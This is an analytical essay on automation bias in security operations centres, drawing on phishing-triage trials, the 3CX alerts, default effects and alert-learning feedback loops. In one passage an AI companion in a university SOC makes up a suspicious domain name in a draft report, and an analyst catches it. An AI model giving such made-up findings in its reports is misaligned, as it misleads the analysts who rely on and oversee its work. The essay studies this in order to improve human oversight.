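The emails came from a set of 93 that Microsoft employees had reported. Experts found that 11 were malicious. The tool had judged all 93 correctly, which left no errors to study, so Bono constructed some. To create a wrong "benign" verdict, he took a malicious email, reversed the verdict and attached an explanation suited to a harmless email of the same sort. For instance, a message impersonating Microsoft 365 got the explanation written for a genuine Microsoft 365 message.

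Five of each analyst's 25 emails were malicious and 20 were harmless. The tool mislabelled one malicious email and one harmless one, giving it a precision and recall of 80%, close to what Microsoft had measured on large samples. The Aware group knew roughly how far to trust the tool, because they had read in the instructions that 80% of "malicious" verdicts and 95% of "not malicious" verdicts were correct.

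### What the tool improved

In normal use, the product closes the emails it classifies as harmless, and analysts see only the others. The participants judged all 25 emails, and Bono calculated how they would have done if they had seen only the ones the product classified as malicious. On that basis, the Aware group found up to 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute as the control group. Their F1 score, which combines precision and recall into one number between 0 and 1, was 0.93, compared with 0.53.

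Those results are for the original 93 emails, on which the tool made no mistakes. Accuracy was lower when the constructed errors were included.

| | Control group | Aware group, tool always right | Aware group, tool at 80% precision and recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 42% | 100% | 88% |
| Recall | 79% | 88% | 70% |
| F1 | 0.53 | 0.93 | 0.77 |

The 100% follows from the method, since analysts can't raise a false alarm if the tool never flags a harmless email and they see only flagged emails. The 70% arises because the tool passes on 80% of the malicious emails and analysts confirm 88% of those. Adjusted for the analysts' experience, recall was 4 points below the control group's. This difference wasn't statistically significant, and Bono concludes that the gains come without a loss of protection. But a rough calculation from the published p-value suggests that a drop in recall of more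 than ten points would also fit the data.

Productivity depends on the same assumptions. If the tool has 80% precision and recall and 20% of emails are malicious, instead of 12%, the productivity gain falls from a factor of 6.5 to 3.1. That is still a large gain for a task that many SOCs struggle to find time for.

Based on a comparison of the Aware and Blind groups, about 83% of the gain came from filtering, which spared analysts from reading emails that the tool judged harmless. The tool's labels (its verdicts and explanations) accounted for the other 17%.

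### The reassuring error

The labels did more to the analysts' mistakes. The next table covers all 25 emails, including those that the product would normally have closed.

| The tool's verdict | What the analysts did | Aware | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Malicious", correct | Identified the malicious email | 88% | 82% |
| "Malicious", wrong | Called a harmless email malicious | 54% | 48% |
| "Benign", correct | Dismissed the harmless email | 86% | 65% |
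| "Benign", wrong | Missed the malicious email | 46% | 17% |

The control group never saw the verdicts, so its figures measure how hard the emails were without help. The differences for "malicious" verdicts were small and not significant. A correct "benign" verdict helped analysts considerably, but a wrong one more than doubled the share who missed the attack. Each analyst judged one such email, and about 26 of 56 people in the Aware group missed the attack, compared with 9 of 52 in the control group. Allowing for chance, the true gap is probably between 12 and 46 percentage points.

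Bono concludes that analysts don't rubber-stamp the tool's "malicious" verdicts, noting that the Aware group spent 53% more time on malicious emails than the control group did. That may be right, but the trial had too few people to show that wrong "malicious" verdicts are harmless. The data would fit a true effect anywhere from 13 points fewer errors to 25 points more. The trial does show that wrong "benign" verdicts mislead analysts.

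A plausible reason for an asymmetry, though, is that explanations for "malicious" verdicts are easier to check. They usually name something the analyst can look at, such as a link to a fake login page. An explanation for a "benign" verdict mostly lists things the tool did not find, so the analyst would have to repeat the whole search to check it.

Some of the deference was also reasonable. Analysts in the control group recognised 83% of the malicious emails in question, but they also called about 35% of harmless emails malicious. Suppose an analyst of that ability thinks an email is malicious, but the tool has labelled it benign. Since 5% of "benign" verdicts are wrong, the chance that the email is malicious is (0.05 × 0.83) / (0.05 × 0.83 + 0.95 × 0.35), or about 11%. Under the trial's scoring, calling it malicious would earn 0.44 points on average and agreeing with the tool would earn 0.89,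 so an analyst who wanted the bonus should have agreed.

This explanation is incomplete because it treats the analyst's impression as a plain yes or no, when a blatant forgery would justify overruling the tool. It also implies that analysts should have accepted nearly every "malicious" verdict, yet they rejected 46% of the wrong ones and 12% of the right ones. Still, the decision to investigate depends heavily on the stakes. In a SOC where a missed phishing email does 100 times as much harm as a false alarm, an 11% chance is ample reason to investigate.

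The gap may not be 29 points for a real tool's mistakes. The emails a real tool misses probably look harmless to people too, so analysts without a tool would miss more than 17% of them and the gap would be smaller. On the other hand, the constructed errors came with explanations that weren't written for those emails. A real tool would write one to fit the email, which might be more convincing and widen the gap. Each analyst also took part in only one session, so the trial can't show whether people learn to distrust "benign" verdicts after seeing a few wrong ones, or stop checking them once a few hundred have been right.

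Another difficulty is that the Aware group's emails were sorted. Its wrongly labelled attack always came between positions 6 and 25, after the five emails the tool had judged malicious, while the control group could see the same email at any point. Some Aware analysts may have missed it because they were tired by then, or because a run of harmless emails had made them less watchful. The Blind group's miss rates would settle this, since that group saw the emails in the same order without the labels, but Bono reports these rates only for the other two groups.

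### Should analysts see what the tool calls benign?

Bono concludes from the asymmetry that a SOC should let the tool close emails it labels "benign". Analysts tend to agree with those verdicts, so showing them the emails takes a lot of time and adds little protection.

Suppose employees report 1,000 emails, and the share of malicious emails and the tool's accuracy match the trial's. Then 200 emails are malicious, and the tool has 80% precision and recall. It flags 200 emails and judges the other 800 benign, but 40 of those 800 are malicious. Reading each email takes about a minute, as it did in the trial.

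| What happens to the 800 emails | Malicious emails caught, of 40 | False alarms | Reading time |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tool closes them | 0 | 0 | None |
| Analysts read them with the verdict | 22 | 106 | 13 hours |
| Analysts read them without the verdict | 33 | 266 | 13 hours |

The case for closing them is the time it takes to review them. In the 200 flagged emails, analysts find about 140 malicious ones in a little over three hours, or one every minute and a half. Reviewing the other 800 takes 13 hours, and with the verdicts showing, analysts find one malicious email every 36 minutes, along with five false alarms. A SOC that already has more work than it can do will usually have a better use for that time. If the tool missed nothing, as on the original 93 emails, all 13 hours would be wasted.

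But the human check still offers more than "little protection", because 54% of the analysts caught the attack even when shown the wrong verdict. Their tendency to agree with the tool lowers the number of malicious emails they would find by about a third, from 33 to 22. At $60 an hour, those 22 would cost about $36 each to find, not counting the time spent on false alarms. That is cheap if even one of them would have led to a stolen payroll password.

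The asymmetry can equally justify hiding the verdict while still showing the email. On the trial's figures, this catches more attacks for the same reading time, but analysts lose the help of correct verdicts and raise about 14 extra false alarms for each extra malicious email they catch. Hiding the verdict is therefore better if a missed attack does more than about 14 times as much harm as a false alarm. This will often be true of phishing, where a false alarm may waste ten minutes and a stolen password may cost thousands of dollars.

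The "without the verdict" figures in this comparison come from the control group, which received its emails in random order. An analyst given only emails the tool has closed would know the verdict without being shown it, so a SOC would have to mix in flagged emails. Instead of reading all 800 closed emails, it could read a random sample of 80. That would take less than an hour and a half, find about three attacks and give a rough estimate of how many the tool is missing.

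A second AI system given the closed emails might show the same deference. In *Trusting the Tool* (2026), researchers asked language models to look for security flaws in 1,832 C and C++ functions and gave them true or false evidence from program-analysis software. Across 16,572 audits with eleven model configurations from four vendors, the models tended to trust false assurances but check false alarms, much like Bono's analysts. The size of the effect varied between models and samples. Moving verification into a separate step reduced the deference, but only one of two models kept the full benefit of true evidence.

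A tool could also show its verdict only when it is sure and otherwise leave the field blank. In a study of clinicians, this approach reduced the negative effects of automation bias overall but increased false negatives (*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, 2025). People may take a blank field as a sign that nothing is wrong.

### Who follows wrong advice

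Beck and colleagues ran the 2,784-person experiment that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites on automation bias. They recruited people in the United States through an online work platform and asked them to check carbon dioxide emissions figures that an AI system had supposedly extracted from tables in company reports. Some participants only had to mark each figure as right or wrong. Others also had to supply the correct figure whenever they rejected one, and this group made fewer corrections and accepted more wrong figures.

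Participants who were sceptical of AI caught errors more reliably than those who favoured automation. These attitudes mattered more than age, sex or other demographic traits. A bonus for accuracy had no consistent effect.

The result about effort applies readily to a SOC. If agreeing with "benign" takes one click and disagreeing means writing a justification, analysts will probably disagree less often, and a bonus for accuracy may not offset this. Beck and colleagues also warn against measuring quality by how often reviewers agree when they have all seen the same suggestion. A SOC makes this mistake if it checks an analyst's closed alerts by having a colleague review them with the same verdict in view.

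But crowdworkers, who are paid for small online tasks, have little stake in the answer and earn more by finishing quickly. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. In all four, experts did work that suited their expertise. Three of the nine also used experts on realistic tasks and found much weaker effects, while several of the others relied on crowdworkers. These differences are a good reason not to apply the crowdwork results directly to analysts. They also make Bono's trial more striking, because its participants were professionals doing a familiar kind of task with money at stake, and a wrong "benign" verdict still misled many of them.

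Training may help people reject wrong advice from AI. *What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at the US military academy at West Point with 702 members of the public from nine countries, all aged about 18 to 26 and with some university education. Participants saw an aircraft for a few seconds and decided whether it was friendly or hostile. They then received advice, supposedly from an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer. When the AI's advice was wrong, the cadets followed it an estimated 8.3% of the time and the public 18.2%. These estimates adjust for age, sex, attitudes to AI and performance in practice rounds.

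The cadets were better at resisting bad advice, but no better at accepting good advice. In both groups, people rejected correct advice that contradicted their first answer much more often than they accepted wrong advice. These rejections made up about 45% of the cases counted.

Kahn and colleagues suggest that West Point's training in AI and decision-making explains the difference, but acknowledge that the study can't prove it. The cadets were also better at the task, getting 77% of the practice rounds right, while the public got 52%, hardly better than guessing. People who can do a task have less reason to rely on advice, and the statistical adjustment may not fully account for the cadets' greater skill. The cadets also took the survey three years later, in 2025 rather than 2022, and in that time many people first saw an AI system give a wrong answer that sounded confident.

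Participants in the study were also told either that the adviser had "undergone extensive testing and training" or that it was still being tested. The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often in the first case (8.5% against 4.6%), while the public hardly reacted. The description of the adviser's competence did affect reliance in the larger survey of 9,000 adults from which the public group came, published by Horowitz and Kahn as *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023). Kahn and colleagues regard the cadets' response as a sign of well-calibrated trust. That would be true if the description were reliable, but in the experiment it was assigned at random and had no connection with whether the advice was right. A vendor's claim that its product is "extensively tested" may therefore most influence the people who have learned to care about testing.

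The study covers only half of the problem a SOC faces. Every participant had to give an answer before seeing the advice, which triage tools seldom require. The software also always showed an aircraft, so nobody could make the other error of automation bias, which is missing something because no system pointed it out.

### The 3CX alerts

People also label alerts, and a "false positive" label can be as hard to overturn as any software verdict. In March 2023, hackers whom security firms have linked to North Korea planted malware in the desktop app of 3CX, a company whose phone software is used by more than 600,000 organisations. The security company SentinelOne (2023) began to see a spike in detections of the app on 22 March. Its software stopped and quarantined the infected installers.

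Some customers asked about this on 3CX's forum. According to TechTarget's *3CX desktop app compromised, abused in supply chain attack*, the moderators seemed to regard it as SentinelOne's mistake and told customers to contact SentinelOne about it. Researchers quoted in Help Net Security's *3CX customers targeted via trojanized desktop app* (2023) said that products from CrowdStrike, ESET and Palo Alto Networks had also flagged the app.

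3CX did check its app after the alerts. Its chief executive, Nick Galea, told The Register that the company had run the app through VirusTotal, which scans files with many antivirus engines, and got the all clear. Vumetric's *3CX thought supply chain attack was a false positive* (2023) reprints his explanation that "we considered the SentinelOne alert a false positive" and that such alerts are not unusual for internet phone apps. ITPro's *Lazarus blamed for 3CX attack as byte-to-byte code match discovered* reports that the company repeated the scan on 29 March with the same result. CrowdStrike published its findings that day, and 3CX confirmed the compromise on 30 March.

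The clean scan was weaker evidence than it looked. SentinelOne's alerts were behavioural, meaning its software had reacted to what the app did when it ran. A scan of an uploaded file mostly examines the file itself, and the attackers had hidden their code in components that normally come with this type of app, one of them signed with a Microsoft certificate. Even SentinelOne's own entry on VirusTotal showed nothing wrong. Running the same scan again a week later added little information. The company believed the reassuring automated result over the alarming one, as many of the analysts in Bono's trial did.

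"False positive" was probably the right label for most of the alerts 3CX had received about its app. Galea also said, according to SC Magazine, that the company had not acted on the warning at once because it gets so many. Cases like this become famous because the label was wrong, while correct labels are rarely written up. The damage seems to have been limited. Zetter Zero Day's *Updates and Timeline for 3CX and X_Trader Hacks* reports that the hackers pursued only a small subset of the infected customers, including cryptocurrency firms, and that there was no evidence they had stolen any cryptocurrency before they were discovered.

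The label had consequences beyond 3CX. The security vendor Fortinet reports that many organisations took the app's behaviour for a false positive and set exceptions, which tell security software to ignore a program. For a SentinelOne customer whose software was quarantining the app by default, an exception would have switched off a working protection.

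## Setting defaults and proposing responses

SentinelOne's software quarantined the infected 3CX installers by default, so a customer who never read the alert was still safe. If the software had asked for permission first, that customer's computers would probably have stayed infected until someone answered. For every response a triage tool can make, someone has to decide whether the tool carries it out by default or proposes it and waits for approval.

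### Four arrangements for one account

Suppose the tool reacts to the accountant's 03:12 login while the overseer on duty is busy with another attack until 08:00. What happens to the account depends on which of four arrangements the SOC has chosen.

| Arrangement | What the tool does | The situation at 08:00 |
|---|---|---|
| Act only if approved | Proposes disabling the account and waits | The account is open and a request is waiting |
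| Act unless vetoed | Announces that it will disable the account at 03:30 | The account has been off since 03:30, whether a thief or the accountant was using it |
| Close unless reopened | Judges the login harmless and closes the alert | The account is open and nothing is waiting |
| Preselected choice among several | Offers four responses with "force a password change" already ticked, and waits | The account is open and a form is waiting |

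Under three of the four, a thief keeps the account for nearly five hours. If the response needs approval or is only preselected, the overseer at least finds it waiting in the morning. A closed alert is no longer in the queue, so someone has to think to look for it, perhaps because money is missing.

When an overseer has only ten seconds for each alert, the preselected response matters more, because the overseer can confirm it with one click instead of thinking about how it compares with the other three. A hurried overseer might also approve a proposal without reading it or let a countdown run out.

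Approval and veto are adjacent levels on the ten-level scale of automation that Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens use. When the overseer isn't looking, a system that needs approval does nothing, while one that acts unless vetoed goes ahead. Which is better depends on how much each mistake costs. Suppose there is a 40% chance that a 03:12 login is by a thief, who would take $10,000 by morning, and that locking out an innocent traveller costs $500. If nobody responds, waiting for approval costs $4,000 on average (40% of $10,000), while acting unless vetoed costs $300 (60% of $500). With these losses, veto is cheaper for any alert with more than about a 5% chance of being a theft.

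Suppose shutting down the payroll server needlessly the night before payday costs $200,000, and leaving an attacker alone until morning costs $50,000. Shutting it down without approval then makes sense only if the chance of an attack is above 80%. A SOC can therefore reasonably let the tool disable a single account unless someone vetoes it, but require approval before the tool stops a server. It can also change this arrangement at night, when fewer people are there to approve anything.

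Overseers also need enough time to use a veto. If the tool gives 15 minutes' notice before acting and each proposal takes five minutes to check, one overseer can check three. If six arrive together, the other three take effect unchecked, even though the overseer had the formal right to stop all six.

### How strongly defaults affect people who do choose

The default determines the outcome when nobody reviews an alert. Researchers disagree about how much it influences people who do review the alert.

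Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues (2019), in *When and Why Defaults Influence Decisions*, combined 58 studies and found that defaults had an average effect of 0.68 standard deviations. If half of a group would pick an option when it isn't the default, an effect of that size means roughly three quarters would pick it when it is. The effect tended to be larger when people took the default as advice from whoever had set it. This is a reason to expect an effect in a SOC, where a box pre-ticked by a security product looks much like expert advice.

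A larger analysis, *The Effectiveness of Nudging* (Mertens, Herberz and colleagues, 2022), covered more than 200 studies of defaults and other nudges (changes to how a choice is presented) and found an average effect size of 0.43. *No Evidence for Nudging After Adjusting for Publication Bias* (Maier, Bartoš and colleagues, 2022) reanalysed the same data and found 0.04, which would raise the share of people choosing an option from 50% to less than 52%.

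The dispute is about unpublished studies. A small study usually needs a large effect to reach statistical significance, so if journals prefer significant results, the published small studies will show inflated effects. Mertens and colleagues had noticed signs of this themselves, but the size of the correction depends on assumptions about how many studies are missing.

The figure of 0.04 is an average over many kinds of nudge, and defaults may do better than most. The corrected estimate for changes to the structure of a choice, the group that includes defaults, was too uncertain to show whether such changes work. Results also varied widely between studies, and some individual effects are too large to dismiss. *The Power of Suggestion* (Madrian and Shea, 2001) reported that when a large American company began enrolling new employees in its pension plan automatically, 86% participated, compared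 with 49% of similar employees who had to sign up.

None of this research studied security analysts, who have a professional duty to consider each case and may be harder to sway than someone filling in a pension form. The evidence supports testing a default before relying on people to override it, but it doesn't give a SOC an estimate of how much a default would influence its analysts.

### How a list of responses steers

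Suppose the tool lists two responses to the 03:12 login. One is "Disable account", with a button, the number of people affected and a note that the action is reversible. The other is "Other action", with an empty text box.

The list influences the overseer most obviously through what it leaves out. The overseer has to think of phoning the accountant unprompted and make the call outside the tool. Detail can also make a listed response easier to choose. An overseer can see what disabling the account would involve, but has to work out any other response under time pressure. Even if the list included "Phone the user" with no further detail, that option would look less solid than one with an impact estimate and a button.

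Choosing "none of these" should be as easy as accepting a response, because extra effort discourages disagreement, as it did in Beck and colleagues' experiment. The option also needs to offer a sensible next step. An overseer who thinks the account may be stolen but that disabling it is premature needs a way to keep the alert open and pass it to tier 2. If overseers can refuse only by closing the alert, they have a poor fall-back, which in the setter model makes people accept more extreme proposals.

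### Analysts who deleted actions but never added one

*It is Not Yet Another Tool*, the study of an AI companion in a university SOC, provides the closest field evidence. Two doctoral students worked there as tier 1 analysts during about 14 months of fieldwork and built the companion to fit how the job was already done. For each ticket, the SOC's record of an alert, the companion drafted a report that ended with a verdict and a recommendation. It could read the SOC's systems but not change them.

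From late April to the end of July 2026, six analysts used the companion on 108 tickets. The researchers compared each draft with the report the analyst filed. Analysts kept at least part of the draft's text in 98 reports (91%) and its verdict in 72 (67%). They kept its recommendation in 74 (69%), and in the other 34 they deleted the proposed action and recommended none. In 26 tickets, they deleted the companion's stated uncertainty and closed the alert as benign. No analyst added an action to a draft or replaced one with something stronger.

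The 69% makes analysts look more compliant than they were, because a draft that called an alert benign proposed nothing to delete.

| Companion's verdict | Tickets | Analyst deleted the proposed action | Analyst kept the recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 38 | 0 | 38 |
| Uncertain | 40 | 24 | 16 |
| Malicious | 30 | 10 | 20 |

Analysts deleted the recommended action in almost half of the 70 tickets that the companion labeled uncertain or malicious, but they usually kept the rest of the draft. By the researchers' measure, the median similarity between the draft and the final text was 94% when analysts deleted the recommendation and 97% when they kept it.

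The researchers conclude that analysts judged for themselves, and many of the tickets support this. Of the 26 alerts that the companion labeled uncertain and analysts closed as benign, 15 came from one rule about Cloudflare tunnels, which make a computer reachable from the internet. Attackers use them, but so do students with their own projects. The analysts knew this, but the companion had no tool that could provide this information. In another ticket, the companion reported malware on a computer because the alert included a link to an example of that malware, and the analyst closed the ticket as benign. On another occasion, an analyst asked where a suspicious domain name in a draft had come from and found that the companion had made it up.

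Analysts also would not accept the companion's findings without seeing its sources. In the first four weeks, when it reported its searches as text, they used it on only three tickets. Use rose sharply after the researchers added screenshots of the pages it had consulted.

But the same counts also fit a less reassuring explanation, that analysts judged only what the companion had proposed. Whenever they changed the action in a draft, they removed it rather than replacing it. The published totals also imply that they closed as benign all 38 tickets the companion had called benign. They made only two verdicts more severe, and the companion had already called both uncertain. Bono's trial found that a wrong "benign" verdict misleads analysts most easily, and these tickets show no analyst overturning one.

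This could have innocent explanations. Most alerts are harmless, so all 38 benign verdicts may have been right. The companion was also quick to suspect an attack, and users of a tool that proposes too much will mostly find things to delete. One analyst told the companion to add a block on the tunnel service to its report, and comparing drafts with final reports could miss such a change. Still, analysts sent the companion a message after the opening request in only 17 of the 108 tickets, and they asked it to search more widely only twice.

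The study doesn't show which explanation is right. It had no control group of analysts handling similar tickets without the companion, so nobody knows how many actions the analysts would have recommended unaided. Independent experts didn't check the outcomes either. Analysts chose when to use the companion, and may have used it for tickets they expected it to handle well. Three of the six analysts accounted for 100 of the 108 tickets. Researchers could distinguish between the two explanations by removing a necessary action from some drafts and counting how often analysts add it back.

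An analyst who knows that students run tunnels has good reason to replace "uncertain" with "benign". But if the report doesn't give that reason, a colleague who reads it after a break-in won't learn that the logs alone had left the question open. The analyst, rather than the software, has then done what March and Simon call uncertainty absorption. Adding a sentence such as "closed because student projects often use these tunnels" would record both the decision and the uncertainty behind it.

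Analysts did readily change one default, the companion's standard instructions for how to investigate and lay out a report. Anyone could write their own version, and about half of the tickets (55) ran under instructions that an analyst had written. By contrast, Microsoft Defender users kept the default ranking in 97.4% of sessions. The university analysts had researchers there to help them change the default, and they had a reason to change it because a better layout saved them from rewriting every report.

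### Pilots and a poor route

The university study does not show whether professionals will look beyond a proposal when the task gives them a good reason to. Layton, Smith and McCoy tested this in an older experiment, reported in *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning* (1994). They asked 30 airline pilots to reroute simulated flights around bad weather, using one of three versions of a computer system.

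Ten pilots had to sketch every route themselves, and the computer worked out the fuel and arrival time. Another ten could also ask the computer for the shortest route within limits they set on turbulence and rain. For the last ten, the computer proposed a route at the start of each case, and they could still request others or sketch their own.

The researchers designed one case so that the automatic proposal would be poor. On a flight from Cheyenne to San Antonio, the computer treated the weather forecast as certain and proposed an eastern route between two severe thunderstorms that could have merged. One of the ten pilots who could only sketch routes chose that route, compared with three of those who could ask for proposals and four of those who received one automatically.

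Smith, McCoy and colleagues' *An Empirical Evaluation of Graphical Interfaces to Support Flight Planning*, a NASA report on the experiment, describes this as one design causing four times as many pilots to accept a poor plan. That is a strong claim to base on four pilots against one in groups of ten, because a gap at least that large would arise by chance about three times in ten.

Nine of the ten pilots who received the proposal automatically also worked out a route in a different direction, so they had not followed the computer blindly. Several of them plotted the better western route but rejected it solely because moderate turbulence was forecast for the last third of the flight. They then fell back on the computer's route, apparently without considering what would happen if the forecast for the storms beside it was wrong. One of them said afterwards that he preferred the western route.

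The clearest effect on the pilots' choices came in an easier case. Of the 20 pilots who could get proposals from the computer, 18 took its fuel-efficient route close to a storm. Only two of the ten who had to sketch their own routes picked that one, and six chose routes farther from the storm. All of these routes were reasonable, but the difference was unlikely to be due to chance. Layton and colleagues attribute it to how the pilots worked. Pilots who sketched a route leg by leg had to zoom in where it passed the storm, and there they noticed how little room it left if the forecast was wrong. Pilots who judged a finished route on a national map could easily miss this.

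The proposals also helped. In another case, four of the ten sketching pilots, but only one of the other 20, turned south into headwinds, which used about 3% more fuel and took about eight minutes longer than going north. In the Cheyenne case, one sketching pilot chose a route that used 24% more fuel than the better western one. If a security tool proposed nothing, analysts would presumably make bad choices of their own.

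The parallel with a SOC is closest when the proposal leaves out something the overseer knows. The computer didn't allow for errors in the forecast. Similarly, a triage tool may have no data showing that the accountant's department closes its books tonight and can't work without the account. Pilots who had to build their own route were more likely to use such knowledge than pilots who were checking a proposed one.

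### Choosing only from what appears

People can also judge every suggestion by their own standards and still reach a conclusion they hadn't planned. In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) studied people writing a short statement about whether social media is good for society. When the writers paused for about two seconds, an AI assistant suggested a continuation. The researchers gave some people only favourable suggestions and others only critical ones.

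In interviews with 19 writers, most said they accepted a suggestion if they broadly agreed with it. They felt in control because they could reject or edit anything. One had planned to write mainly about the benefits of social media, but accepted critical suggestions about fake news and harassment because "they weren't wrong". Rejected suggestions could also influence what people wrote about, since some writers used their next sentences to argue against them.

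The researchers also analysed 1,291 writing sessions from an earlier experiment, 462 of them without AI. If a writer saw at least one suggestion about a topic, the odds that the topic appeared in their text were 3.97 times as high. If 20% of people would otherwise mention a topic, that would raise the share to about 50%. When only the words people wrote themselves were counted, the odds were still 1.65 times as high, which would raise 20% to about 29%.

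Some of this association probably runs the other way. The assistant based its suggestions on the text so far, so someone already writing about loneliness would get suggestions about loneliness. Bhat and colleagues acknowledge that their work isn't strictly causal. The differences between groups are harder to explain by reverse causation. People with the critical assistant wrote more about addiction and bullying than people without AI, and those with the favourable assistant wrote more about worldwide connections.

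The researchers compare this with the influence of newspapers, which affect which issues readers think about, though they may not change readers' opinions on them. Similarly, if a draft discusses the accountant's flight booking, the analyst editing it spends time on travel instead of on the rule that forwards the accountant's mail, whether or not they agree with what the draft says about the booking. The effect could be weaker in a SOC, where an analyst has logs to check, a triage tool doesn't normally argue for one side, and missing an attack has consequences that writing an opinion in four minutes does not.

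A tool can instead ask for the person's own plan and comment on it. In *AI, Help Me Think—but for Myself*, Reicherts, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had 21 people make investment decisions with one assistant that built on their own reasoning and another that made recommendations. The first fitted better with how they thought and led to slightly better decisions, while the second gave them more new ideas for less effort. Participants were evenly split on which they preferred. Writing a plan first might help an overseer who has an hour for a serious incident, but it would be hard to justify for each of 100 alerts a day.

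### How many responses to show

A longer list of proposed responses is less likely to leave out the best one but takes longer to read. Suppose a list of one contains the best response 60% of the time, a list of two 80%, three 90% and four 95%. Assessing each response takes five minutes, or $5 of the overseer's time. If missing the best response costs $60, adding a second response saves $12 on average, a third $6 and a fourth only $3, so the list should stop at three because the fourth saves less than it costs to assess. If missing the best response costs $1,000, the fourth saves $50 on average and should be included.

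*Right-Sizing Communication and Recommendation Set Size in AI-Assisted Search* (Dong, Jhunjhunwala and Kanoria, 2026) models this trade-off mathematically for shopping assistants. It represents a shopper's tastes and each product as points on a sphere with *d* dimensions, one for each feature that matters. The closer a product is to the shopper's point, the more it is worth to them. The shopper first describes their tastes, and a more precise description takes more effort. The assistant then shows *n* products, and the shopper takes the best one. The effort of looking through the list is proportional to the logarithm of *n*. The model finds the precision and list length that leave the shopper with the most value after subtracting both kinds of effort.

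The best policy is a vaguer description and a longer list when describing one's tastes becomes harder, and a more precise description and a shorter list when looking through options becomes harder. The ideal list length grows exponentially with the number of features, because the assistant has to cover combinations of whatever the shopper left unsaid. For 15 features and a growth exponent of 0.15, Dong and colleagues give an ideal length of 15, although their formula yields about 9.

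These results assume an assistant that draws its suggestions at random from what the shopper might like. A better-tuned assistant can give more weight to what the shopper said. With such an assistant and many features, the best policy is to use only the method that takes the shopper less effort, so the shopper either describes their tastes and sees one product or says nothing and browses a long list.

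The general advice also applies in a security operations center (SOC). An overseer who can easily give the tool instructions, such as "don't lock anyone out before payday," needs fewer options than one who can't instruct it at all. A long incident report takes so much effort to check that one good draft may be better than five, and the paper makes the same point about AI research reports.

Several of the model's assumptions fit a SOC badly, though. It assumes that the assistant acts only in the shopper's interest, while a vendor may prefer responses that make more use of its product. It also assumes that the shopper always recognises the best item on the list, but an overseer who has never contained a ransomware attack may not recognise the best response. Finally, it assumes that search effort grows with the logarithm of the list's length, so going from 8 options to 16 adds no more effort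 than going from one to two. For an analyst who has to think through each response, it would add about eight times as much work, so the model probably recommends longer lists than a SOC should use.

The shopper in the model also has to choose something from the list. An overseer looking at four ways to restrict the accountant's account may need to phone the accountant before choosing any of them, and the model does not include that option.

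## Tracking how initiative shifts to the tool over time

Taking the initiative means being the first to raise a question, a suspicion or a course of action. An overseer who thinks of phoning the accountant before reading the proposed responses has taken it, while one who phones only when the tool suggests it has left it to the tool. The difference may not matter on a single night, but over a year a SOC can drift from the first habit to the second without anyone deciding that it should. When that happens, its overseers keep their formal authority but lose much of their real authority.

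This can happen in at least three ways, each with a sign that an overseer can look for.

| What happens | Sign |
|---|---|
| The tool learns from decisions it shaped | Confirmed attacks of one kind fall in step with the number of alerts read, but the share of read alerts that prove real doesn't fall |
| People lose practice and stop searching unprompted | Fewer investigations begin with a person's own suspicion, and analysts do worse on cases without the tool |
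| An update changes the tool's priorities without an overseer's approval | The same old alerts get a new order or new verdicts, and nobody in the SOC decided on a change |

### When unread alerts count as harmless

Suppose attackers log in with stolen passwords 20 times a month, and each login sets off a new-country alert. Another 180 new-country alerts a month are harmless, so 10% of the 200 come from attacks. The number of alerts the software shows analysts is proportional to the share of past alerts that its records list as attacks. That share starts at the correct 10%, and analysts then read a random half of the alerts. They recognise every attack among the alerts they read.

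In the first month, analysts read 100 of 200 alerts and confirm 10 attacks. The other 100 alerts contain 10 more, but the software records unread alerts as benign. Its records therefore show an attack rate of 5% instead of the true 10%, so it shows analysts half as many alerts the next month.

| Month | Alerts read | Attacks confirmed | Attacks that happened | Rate in the records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
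| 1 | 100 | 10 | 20 | 5% |
| 2 | 50 | 5 | 20 | 2.5% |
| 3 | 25 | 2.5 | 20 | 1.25% |

On a chart of confirmed attacks, this can be mistaken for attackers giving up. The share of attacks among the alerts that analysts did read distinguishes the two. It stays at one in ten every month, but would have fallen to about one in 19 if the attackers had halved their efforts.

The decline is slower when analysts read more, but it doesn't stop. If they start by reading 90% of the alerts, they confirm 18 attacks in the first month and fewer than six in the twelfth.

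The remedy is to leave unread alerts unlabelled, read a random 5% of them, and count each of those as 20. In the first month, analysts would read 5 of the 100 unread alerts. These contain half an attack on average, which counts as 10. Adding the 10 confirmed attacks gives the true total of 20. Leaving alerts unlabelled without reading this sample would be enough only if the alerts analysts already read were chosen at random, as they are in this example. Real software picks the alerts that look most suspicious, which are a poor guide to the rest.

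A sample this small gives only a rough estimate of missed attacks. In more than half of all months, the five alerts would contain no attack, so the estimate would be zero. If the true number is 10 a month, even an estimate from a full year of samples would typically be off by about four a month. The SOC should therefore pool many months of samples before using them to change what analysts read.

The loop doesn't arise if analysts read every alert of that kind, if a fixed rule sets how many they read, or if the labels come from another source, such as forensic reports on break-ins. It is weaker for attacks such as ransomware, where the damage is obvious and leads people to correct the records, than for insider thefts that nobody discovers.

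Analysts can also mislabel alerts they have read. In Bono's trial, nearly half of the analysts who saw a wrong "benign" verdict on a malicious email missed the attack. A tool trained on their answers would learn to repeat its own error.

### Two systems that learn from analysts

Sophos, a security company that monitors its customers' networks, uses software that learns from its analysts' triage to predict whether an analyst would investigate an alert. *Automated Alert Classification and Triage (AACT)* (Turcotte, Labrèche and Paquette, 2025) describes how it works. For each new alert, AACT calculates how often analysts investigated similar alerts over the past day, week and month, where similar alerts are those in the same category or involving the same account or machine. A classifier combines these rates with other features, such as how long ago the category last appeared, and AACT closes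 the alert if the predicted probability of an investigation is below a threshold. The customer's own past investigation rate for the category influences the prediction most, and this is the kind of figure that was wrong in the example.

Over six months, AACT handled about 3.1 million alerts and closed 61% of them. The team estimated that it wrongly closed 1.36% of the alerts that needed investigation.

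The team took two steps against this loop. When it trains later versions, it leaves out alerts that AACT closed. In one six-month dataset, this excluded 728,834 of 1.2 million alerts, so without this step most of the training labels would have been AACT's own output. The team also sends analysts a sample of the alerts that AACT would otherwise close, drawn from each category so that rare alerts are included. This sampling overrepresents rare alerts, and the team doesn't report in the paper whether it corrected for this when it calculated the 1.36%.

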